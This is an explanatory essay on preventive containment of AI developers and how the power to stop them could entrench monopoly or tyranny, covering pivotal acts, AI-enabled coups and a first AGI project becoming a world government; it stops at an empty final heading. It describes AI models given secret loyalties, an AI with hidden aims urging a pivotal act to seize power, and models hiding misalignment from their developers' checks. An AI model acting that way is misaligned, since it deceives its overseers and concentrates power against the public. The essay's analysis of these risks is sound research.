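# Preventive containment as a route to AI monopoly and entrenched power

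## What would it mean to stop a reckless AI developer before harm occurs?

Preventive containment means stopping or restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that is judged likely to cause harm, before it does so. The idea comes from people who fear that a single careless project could cause a catastrophe nobody could repair. But whoever receives the authority to stop such a project could also turn it on competitors, critics or foreign rivals, and use it to make their own position permanent.

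Only a few organisations, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, and also lists Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Training uses large clusters of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The finished weights are a computer file. Some developers keep the file secret and sell access to the model, while others publish it as an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run or modify.

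The feared catastrophes include people using models to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and models acting in ways their developers cannot control. Opinions on the size of the danger differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

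### Acting before or after

The alternative to prevention is reactive containment, which means limiting the damage after a dangerous system exists or has acted. Societies handle most technologies this way, and one advantage is that everyone can see what went wrong before deciding what to forbid.

With AI, a reaction after harm occurs may come too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which fill data centres that a government can find, while running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so a company or state that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove that no copy survived. A government that waits until the model exists must therefore watch small groups of chips everywhere instead of a modest number of large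 ones. Barnett considers weak enforcement, or a state's refusal to accept inspections, reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. As Barnett grants, the argument depends on how developers currently build AI. Prevention would lose much of its advantage if small clusters became enough for training.

Prevention also requires an enforcer, meaning whoever holds the power to stop developers. Its proper target is the reckless developer, one whose precautions fall well short of the danger of what it is building. Hardly anyone in the industry defends recklessness. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls building AI too fast "reckless" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that asks the industry to slow down. But there is no agreed test for how fast is too fast, and those who call a developer reckless may gain from doing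 so.

An enforcer can err by stopping a developer that would have caused no catastrophe (a false positive) or by leaving alone a developer that then causes one (a missed threat). Only missed threats are sure to come to light, because no one can observe what a stopped project would have done.

### The arithmetic of the least careful developer

Prevention is appealing largely because the danger may be spread very unevenly among developers. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that in a world with many capable developers, the risk depends on how carefully each one trains and tests its models, and on whether it will hold them back when something looks wrong.

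Suppose, then, that five developers are at work over some fixed period. Four of them each carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the fifth carries 20%. If the five chances are independent, the world escapes only when all five developers avoid disaster, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.99)⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 0.23, or about 23%.

Once the enforcer stops the fifth developer, the chance is

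1 − (0.99)⁴ ≈ 0.04, or about 4%.

Stopping the one reckless developer would remove more than four-fifths of the total risk. Halving the risk at each of the four careful developers instead would lower the total only to about 22%.

The calculation assumes that the possible disasters are independent, though how much they overlap matters little. If they overlapped as much as possible, the total risk would be 20% before the intervention and 1% after it; if no two could happen together, it would be 24% before and 4% after. A more troublesome kind of dependence is that the intervention could change how the remaining developers behave. They might hurry to win the stopped developer's customers, or hire its staff and adopt its habits. If the risk from each of the four rose from 1% to 6% as a result, the total would return to about 22%.

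It also assumes that somebody knows the probabilities, but nobody can find a figure such as 20% in a developer's accounts. An enforcer that stopped a careful developer by mistake would leave the reckless one in place and reduce the total risk by less than one percentage point.

The last assumption is that the enforcer adds no danger of its own. If giving someone the power to stop developers carried a 20% chance of a comparable disaster, such as a permanent tyranny, the total would return to its original value. The case for prevention therefore depends on comparing the risk from the developer with the risk from the enforcer, but the simple sum includes only the developer's.

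### The instruments, in order of force

The means of stopping a developer run from paperwork to war.

Disclosure duties are the mildest measure. A legislature can require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, names laws of this type in California, New York and Illinois, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports on California's, known as SB 53. Companies can also make such promises without a law. Six of them signed a joint commitment with the White House in September 2026 that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Legislatures can repeal disclosure laws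 and companies can drop their promises with little lasting effect on anyone's ability to build AI. Disclosure doesn't stop a developer by itself, but it supplies evidence that an enforcer might act on.

Governments can block a finished model's release or have the model withdrawn. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A block is easy to lift. When the US government restricted Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, the company restored access about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). But the developer may go on using a blocked model internally, and no order can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

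Licensing shifts the burden to the developer, who must first obtain permission, normally from a national regulator. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff put forward in December 2026, would require approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A regulator that refuses a licence can grant it later, but by then the applicant may have lost its lead. The licensing system is harder to remove than any one decision is to reverse, since firms that already hold licences may come to like a rule that keeps newcomers out. In the extreme case, which economists call regulatory capture, rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations of regulatory capture when Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June 2026.

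Governments can also act one stage earlier by denying the developer chips. This suits the few governments with authority over the chip industry because, as Barnett points out, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Such a government can easily lift an export ban, but it cannot give back the months the target has lost. A ban is harder to impose late, since chips that have already spread are difficult to find. Bans don't work perfectly either. Hashim and colleagues report that American lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 about chips allegedly diverted to China.

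Caps on training forbid the largest training runs, usually by setting a compute threshold, which is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run may use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A government can cap developers on its own territory, but a cap that binds everyone requires many states to act together. Officials can raise the threshold at any time to let training resume. Keeping the cap effective is harder because algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²² in three years. The enforcer would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict research as well, so its reach would tend to grow.

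Seizure means that a state takes over a developer's data centres, weights or staff. It requires physical control of the project's site. The state can later return buildings and machines, but because weights can be copied, it could not easily prove that it had kept none of them.

Sabotage is a secret way to stop a developer, for example by damaging its chips or breaking into its network to corrupt a training run. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to use it, but a company with a sufficiently capable hacking system might also manage it. The developer can replace chips and repeat training runs, so the physical effect may be temporary, but it cannot easily appeal because the attacker stays hidden.

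Military force is an option only for states, and its worst effects are irreversible. A strike on a data centre may kill the people inside and start a war. Barnett mentions the threat of force, alongside diplomatic and economic pressure, as a way to handle a few states that refuse to let others track their chips. A threat is much more reversible than a strike because the state can withdraw it.

### Five kinds of enforcer

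The enforcer could be a single company, a group of companies, a government, a coalition of states or an international body.

There is no clear example of one company stopping another. The closest case is indirect. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) notes that another private entity raised security claims about Fable 5 before the government issued its order. Theorists describe a bolder version called a pivotal act, a decisive step by which a leading developer would keep everyone else from building dangerous AI.

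The clearest proposal for a group of companies came on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The US government became an actual enforcer with the Fable 5 order, the first time it had told an AI company to restrict one of its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

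A coalition of states appears in Amodei's June 2026 essay, which urges democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an international body would administer the agreement through an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China.

### The power to stop anyone

Each of these enforcers would need to know what developers are building and have some means of making them stop. Inspectors who can locate a dangerous training run can also locate a harmless one, and an order that takes a hazardous model offline could also take down a safe model from a company the government dislikes. The Fable 5 case shows how little outsiders may learn about which kind of model an order has stopped. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the government's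 letter gave no specific details of its security concern, and disputed what the company understood the grounds to be. Anthropic had its own interest in saying so, but the complaint fits the assessment in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that the United States now has the power to stop a frontier model from spreading but no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should be enough.

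Such a power could harm people by concentrating power or, more seriously, by entrenching it. Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military capability to fewer actors, with fewer others able to check them, and it may be temporary. Entrenchment is power concentration that its holder can protect from later challenge by markets, courts, elections or rivals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction would fail. It also warns that spreading AI widely is not automatically safe, since dangerous capabilities may then escape effective monitoring.

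Preventive containment could entrench power because rivals are among the usual checks on power, and the enforcer's job is to stop some of them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers the most extreme case, in which a single entity controls all transformative AI, and argues that this would remove the competition that guards against misuse and could make the entity's power permanent. A weaker enforcer would pose less of this danger, but it might fail to stop a determined developer backed by a government. An enforcer strong enough to stop a dangerous project may be strong enough to stop anyone, including a harmless developer that might one day challenge it.

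## How could the power to stop developers turn into lasting control?

Suppose a government sets up an agency to stop reckless AI developers. The agency shuts down the largest projects at three companies but lets a fourth continue because its precautions look adequate. The fourth company soon takes on the others' customers and many of their engineers. It also has models that nobody else may build. Without competitors, it can sell the public a weaker model and keep the best one for its own research. Few people outside the company still know enough about the most advanced models to notice misconduct, and the agency starts to rely on the company's engineers and software to find the next reckless project. After some years, the agency and the company can hardly work without each other. A later government that wanted to end the arrangement would have no other developer to turn to, and the company's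 models might already be running the government's own offices.

This could happen without anyone plotting it, because an official could defend every decision on safety grounds at the time. The outcome isn't certain, since a court, an election or a foreign developer could interrupt the process at several points. How worrying it is depends on how much each stage contributes to lasting control, and there is now evidence about some of the stages.

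### How far behind a stopped rival falls

How much the remaining developer gains from a rival's removal depends on how fast the field is moving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

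At that pace, a developer three months behind the leader trails by a factor of

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8.

If the leader's best model can handle tasks of 24 hours, the follower's can handle tasks of about 13 and a half. Now let an enforcer freeze the follower for a year while the leader continues. The follower ends up 15 months behind, and the factor becomes

2^(15/3.6) ≈ 18.

By then, the leader's model can do tasks that take about 240 hours, or six working weeks, while the follower's is still limited to tasks of 13 and a half hours. If the ban then ended and both developers moved at the same speed, the follower would stay 15 months behind indefinitely.

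Freezing the leader for three months would instead let the follower catch up, provided it could keep up its pace with nobody ahead to learn from. Freezing both for the same period would leave the factor at 1.8. A long pause that binds everyone therefore does less to concentrate power than a short one that exempts the leader.

The figure of 18 holds up fairly well against measurement error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error either way would put the one-year factor between about 14 and 25. The horizon estimates were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that error would affect both developers alike and largely cancel out. The assumption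 of a steady pace is more doubtful, because the frozen developer might learn from published research and a leader with no rival close behind might slow down.

A time horizon eighteen times as long also doesn't give a developer eighteen times the power. METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models do worse on messier work. Their horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model that can debug software for six weeks may still be bad at running a government ministry.

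*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI had observed on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. If the estimates were too long by the same factor for leader and follower, the ratio between their horizons would not change. But Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict, and slower growth would leave a rival that had been stopped less far behind.

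Even on the kind of task METR uses, increasing a time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The irregularity is between about 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters less for models that already work at the scale of days.

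Power also depends on chips, money, legal authority and weapons. A state with an army and a frozen model may still outmatch a company with a much better model. The value of a lead also doesn't rise steadily with its size. If both models can find the flaw in a bank's software, the better model's longer horizon adds little, but if only one can, its owner has a capability the other lacks.

### What insiders already have

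An enforcer, or the developer it favours, may keep capabilities that it denies to everyone else. A milder form of this gap already exists between AI companies and their customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. They said these models are difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some think the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and give no measure of the gap, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years.

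In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated from METR's chart of Anthropic's models that the company's internal models led its public ones by about 5 points on average on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Allowing for the period when Fable was off the market raised the figure to 5.4. The increase is small, but it is awkward for advocates of prevention because an order that blocks only the release can increase the developer's private lead.

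That lead is valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders could not use it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the remark, along with Sottiaux's claim that the productivity gain let the team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has an interest in praising OpenAI's product, but METR's investigation of Anthropic also supports the idea that such a lead is valuable. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models have been improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's own contribution to research. Someone looking only at the public models could have missed this acceleration.

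Even with the same model, insiders could do much more than the public because they have more computing power to run it. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much as ordinary users have.

Much of this gap comes from caution. A developer that thinks its new model could help people build weapons ought to hold it back. But, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It protects the public from misuse by outsiders but leaves insiders with the hazard and the advantage. An enforcer that forbade dangerous releases while allowing internal use would make this arrangement official. A ban on training such models would avoid this, since nobody would have them.

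### Fewer people who could notice

Rivals, researchers and journalists can check a powerful developer only if they can find out what it is doing. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company, including data on training and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

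This motive is reasonable, and a supporter of preventive containment should share it, but a developer with something to hide could give the same reason. Two safeguards remained in this case. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and which conclusions rested on them, and engineers at competing companies could judge whether the published part was plausible. An enforcer that had closed the competing companies would no longer have had their engineers checking what it published.

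### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the extreme case, in which only one leading project remains, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The paper is about merging Western projects rather than stopping them, but an enforcer that stopped every developer except one would produce much the same result.

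Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would concentrate power in several ways. It would gather more resources than any one of several competitors could, and it would face no one with both the expertise and the incentive to expose it. It would also have less reason to share its technology, whereas competing companies must sell better products sooner and at lower prices, which keeps the rest of the world closer to the frontier. And the project would grow closer to the US government. The President could hardly work closely with five projects but might with one, and the government and the project would then be less able to restrain each other.

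Careful design might reduce these risks. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or to invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such arrangements would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell access to survive, but a monopoly would do so only because a policy required it to, and a policy is easier to reverse than competitive pressure. They had also seen no convincing explanation of what would make the project respect its limits once it had become hugely powerful.

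The benefits of a single project look less certain than its supporters hope. It would stop Western companies from racing one another, but regulation could also restrain that race, and competitors sometimes push each other towards safety by inspecting each other's products. Pooling Western chips might increase the lead over China and so give the United States time to slow down at a critical moment. It might equally prompt China to pool its own chips or try harder to steal the project's model weights. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them, but it would be a more valuable target.

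In a rough research note, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising is probably net bad because it would concentrate power. They hold more firmly that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They would change their minds if, for example, several projects turned out to be impossible to secure, regulation failed to curb racing, or someone designed checks that a single project could not escape.

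The verdict also depends on how they weigh the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, against the danger of concentrated power. Both put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and they had not modelled the trade-off. A reader who put that chance at 50% could accept nearly all the rest of the analysis and still prefer a single project, provided that centralising made misaligned AI less likely, which they doubt. The verdict also does not settle the case of an enforcer that stops one developer out of five, leaving four competitors.

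### Taking power with fewer accomplices

A lead in technology doesn't by itself make anyone a ruler. In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden describe how a small group might use AI to seize control of a state. They start from the premise that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and that some of these people refuse. If AI systems did these jobs and took orders from a single leader, that leader would no longer have to fear refusal.

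The leader of an AI company or a government might also have exclusive access to models much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Or a developer might give its models secret loyalties, training them to behave normally for users but serve one person's interests at critical moments. If those models helped build the next generation, they could pass on their loyalties.

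Preventive containment could worsen each of these dangers. Stopping rivals makes exclusive access more likely. It also leaves fewer skilled outsiders to search a model for hidden loyalties, which are hard to find even when many people are looking. The enforcer would have inspectors, a record of where the chips are, and legal authority to close a project. A plotter inside the enforcer would want all three, because they could help the plotter close the project most likely to uncover the plot.

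Nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way. It would require AI reliable enough to replace soldiers and officials, and plotters who trust it. Their trust could be misplaced, because an AI that would overthrow a government for someone might keep the power for itself. People who worry mainly about uncontrolled AI therefore have a reason to worry about coups too.

### The first project as a world government

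Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it. The project would have to decide whose instructions its AGI should follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AI then improved itself very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion", the project could soon have superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. This might give it a large enough advantage to disarm other countries without bloodshed and automate almost the entire economy. It could also prevent others from building superintelligence, by sabotage, persuasion or force. At that point, preventive containment would amount to world domination. Nobody could force the project to hand power back, although it could still choose to.

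How likely this is depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, how well the project can manage without outside suppliers, and who runs it. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up ruling, because its government starts with much more force and can monitor the company or take it over. A government's project has no comparable domestic check, though foreign states might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until it shared the model weights. They would have less leverage over a joint project of several states, whose members would have to check one another.

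The note is explicitly unfinished, and its recommendations are tentative. One is to govern the project under an interim agreement that members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. This would help against gradual entrenchment but would do little against a project that had become strong enough to ignore the deadline.

More recent evidence has made the scenario somewhat more plausible. After the findings about Anthropic, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards the view that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the more extreme claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still come later. Davidson still considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable,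 and without one competitors would have much longer to catch up.

### Restraint can also spread power

An unrestrained race may also end in one winner, although the argument so far has compared a world with an enforcer to one in which several developers go on checking each other. Training could become so expensive that only one project can afford it, or a government could take over the leading companies for reasons of national security. The leader's own models might also speed up its research. If the leader progressed twice as fast as the follower in the earlier example, it would turn a three-month lead into a factor of 18 within a year, even if no developer were frozen. METR estimates a speedup of about twofold for Anthropic, but this compares the company with its own past, and other developers are presumably speeding up too.

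Hadshar and Davidson think a single winner is avoidable. For instance, the market has room for a second project as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and competition law discourages monopoly. Even so, they are very concerned that the leader could use self-improving AI to gain an unbeatable advantage. The winner of a free race would also have won by being fast, which is a poor qualification for ruling. Racing makes both accidents and coups more likely, because defences against them take time and money to build.

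Restrictions that apply to the leading developer could therefore spread power. Dario Amodei has suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, in which a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, goes further and proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Brinton would let companies use only released models for their internal research. Under either Patel's or Brinton's rule, a company that thought its new model too dangerous to release couldn't use it for that research either. Insiders would lose much of their private lead, and outsiders would have a chance to find a model's faults before it helped build the next one. But a company in a hurry might release a model it should have held back.

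Hadshar and Davidson list other ways to restrain the leader. Outsiders could supervise how it trains and uses its models, and the law could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The law could also require it to sell competitors the weights of any model that took a tenth of the effective computation of its best one, which would limit how far ahead it could get. They believe such measures, done well, could make an unbeatable lead very unlikely. But selling weights conflicts with the aim of preventing a catastrophe, because it gives the model to every buyer, including any reckless ones.

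All of these rules need an enforcer that can overrule the strongest developer. If the leading company held that power, it would have little reason to restrain itself. A government could enforce the rules, but if it restrained the leader for three months so that a domestic competitor could catch up, it would have to accept that a foreign competitor would get three months closer too.

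## Should a leading developer shut down the others itself?

A company with a strong enough AI could end every rival project itself, without settling who should be the enforcer. The best-known argument for something like this is *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

1. Alignment, which here means little more than building a powerful AI that does not kill everyone, has to work on the first AI that could. If it fails, nobody is left to try again.
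2. Others soon catch up. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.
3. If all the big developers agreed to hold back, they would only gain time, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both would do more.
4. A weak, safe AI doesn't solve the problem, because it can't stop the next developer from building a strong one. Using it to improve public debate wouldn't stop that developer either.
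5. So while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one.

Yudkowsky calls shutting down the other developers a pivotal act, though the term originally covered more than shutdowns. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the original definition, an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and suggests that most people picked up the term without reading it. In *AGI Ruin*, the act has the narrower purpose of keeping others from destroying the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a recommendation, and he thinks a much weaker act would not be enough.

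### How bad the alternative has to be

Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense to someone who expects almost everyone to die otherwise, even though it sounds monstrous.

Suppose the attempt has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, it has an even chance of stopping the other projects, and if they carry on, the original danger remains. Let b be the chance of catastrophe if the developer does nothing. With the attempt, the chance becomes

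0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × b = 0.4 + 0.3b.

If the risk without an attempt (b) is 95%, the attempt lowers it to about 69%. If b is 20%, the attempt raises it to 46%. The break-even point is about 57%, so two people who agree on every detail of the attempt could still disagree about whether to try it, because they estimate b differently. The calculation also counts a successful shutdown as a good outcome, which it may not be.

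The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism but rejects the pivotal act. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger without any single decisive step, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the opportunities an unaligned AI would need to grow quickly. Christiano concedes that a political solution would be an unusual success by historical standards, but gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival, which makes low odds a weak reason for Yudkowsky to dismiss regulation.

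Some of the premises look weaker four years later. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* notes that AI has so far improved gradually and that training a frontier model takes far more resources than it did in 2022. It argues that governments could hold back dangerous AI for well over two years if they were serious, and cites a newer book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in support. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had only denied that restraint could last forever. That reading is fair, but a long delay would still be valuable because alignment researchers mainly need time.

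### The harm done by planning it

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, criticised the idea two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. People were already discussing it, and Critch had met at least a dozen who were serious about it. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) argues that a company would do harm by intending to shut down the others, even if it never got the chance.

Rivals would learn of the plan, for instance from staff who changed jobs, and would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety. They would race harder and take more risks. The company would need to hire people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect that anyone who disagreed was planning to defect. Critch adds in a later post that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might take the AI and use it for their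 own idea of the greater good. If the company did obtain a decisive technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

These are predictions, and there is little experience to test them against. Critch reported in 2022 that the leading labs did not hold this philosophy. One commenter doubted that the intention would matter much, because companies already had plenty of reasons to race. That is probably true of the race for customers. But a company that loses customers can try to win them back, while one that expects the winner to destroy it expects no second chance, so it might accept risks that no commercial rivalry would justify.

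Another commenter suggested a middle course in which nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning developer that finds itself able to carry one out should do so, since ill-meaning ones will do it anyway. This would avoid some of the trouble with hiring, but it wouldn't do much to reassure rivals, who can't see the leader's intentions and may well consider themselves the well-meaning ones.

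### Several institutions instead of one

Critch agrees that the world may need a way to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, but objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to do it. In June 2022, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed that many institutions could bring about the same change together.

The example is an "AI immune system", in which computers everywhere become much more secure and a worldwide network of devices can shut down any computer that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but what Critch calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed or installed a part of it. Critch thinks a process would be safer, because it would change the world piece by piece, and more practical, because no one would have to fear a single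 group trying to remake the world. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but draws the opposite conclusion, that anything that powerful is too dangerous for one actor to attempt.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would still have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. This is a strong objection, because a process divides the work of enforcement but doesn't remove the need for it. Still, the division matters. A state that controls the devices on its own territory can switch them off if others abuse the system, though it can also do so to protect a reckless project of its own.

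Another commenter defended keeping single acts among the options. Flaws can go unnoticed in plans with many steps and participants, and a committee may still be talking when a less careful developer launches its AI. A project that waits for permission may therefore allow great harm, even if it causes none itself. How much this matters depends on how fast AI progresses in the final stages of development. If an AI went from harmless to world-dominating within weeks, few international processes could keep up, but gradual progress would give institutions more time to respond.

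### Would governments do it?

Critch objected mainly that the argument for pivotal acts assumes the developer must do everything itself. A company will probably have other surprising capabilities well before it has AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders who did not believe in the danger. Those people could then help bring in regulation.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered in the comments with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists modify pathogens in ways that make them more transmissible or dangerous. Governments had seen frightening results and heard plenty of ideas for regulating the work, but they still hadn't banned it. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022) describes a disagreement between some experts who wanted stricter US rules and other researchers who argued that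 the experiments could help them understand pathogens and make vaccines. Wentworth expected AI to be even harder to regulate, since everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody has a giant economic incentive to make one. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first and then come back to AI.

Critch partly conceded the point and, as a detached observer, might have bet on Yudkowsky's side, but didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive. Another commenter questioned the comparison, because a state that tolerates a danger to its citizens may react differently to proof that an AI could overthrow the state itself. Someone else replied that COVID-19 had also put states under severe strain.

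About a year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development. The Fable 5 order of June 2026 is further evidence that a government can act quickly against a powerful company. But the order covered one company's model for about two weeks, which is far less than a worldwide ban on dangerous training.

The example shows that governments often fail to ban dangerous research, but not whether a company could do better. Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely. A critic in the same discussion doubted this, because the company would have to defeat every country's armed forces and then govern, or persuade existing governments to go along. Persuading them beforehand might well be easier.

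### The case against secrecy

A company that had given up on governments would also have to hide its plans from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy worsens the risks of both losing control of AI and concentrating power. If only a small group inside the company knows what its best AI can do, only that group can look for signs of misalignment, and its members are likely to share blind spots. The same few people would decide what goals the AI should have, and legislators and the public would find out too late to object.

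One objection is that openness would help rivals by showing them what is possible, but Kokotajlo expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. That may be too confident when a result reveals an unexpected approach, but a company can tell outsiders what its model can do and how it behaved in tests without publishing its weights or training methods. This compromise is of little use for a pivotal act, because the people who most need to know about the act are those who would try to prevent it.

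### Who checks the AI?

Shutting down the others depends on an AI that does what its makers want, and if the company keeps the AI secret, only its makers can check that it does. Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour in a weak AI tells us much about a strong one, or that people could foresee everything a smarter AI's plan would do. If he is right, the developer can't safely rely on the AI it needs. Christiano is more hopeful, because he thinks that in almost every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* makes a similar point about computer security, where its author could have followed basically everything the AI models of April 2026 did, given an explanation.

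That is encouraging, but someone can understand every step of a plan without knowing what else the AI wants. A commenter on the 2026 review reads Anthropic's reports as showing that assurance about its models' alignment is falling, because the company's methods rely on models being too weak to hide misalignment. The review's author had not read those reports but found the claim very possible. An AI with hidden aims would have a strong reason to recommend a pivotal act, since the act would give it power and remove its competitors.

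Even a perfectly obedient AI would reassure only the people giving it orders. Everyone else would also have to trust the company.

### The day after

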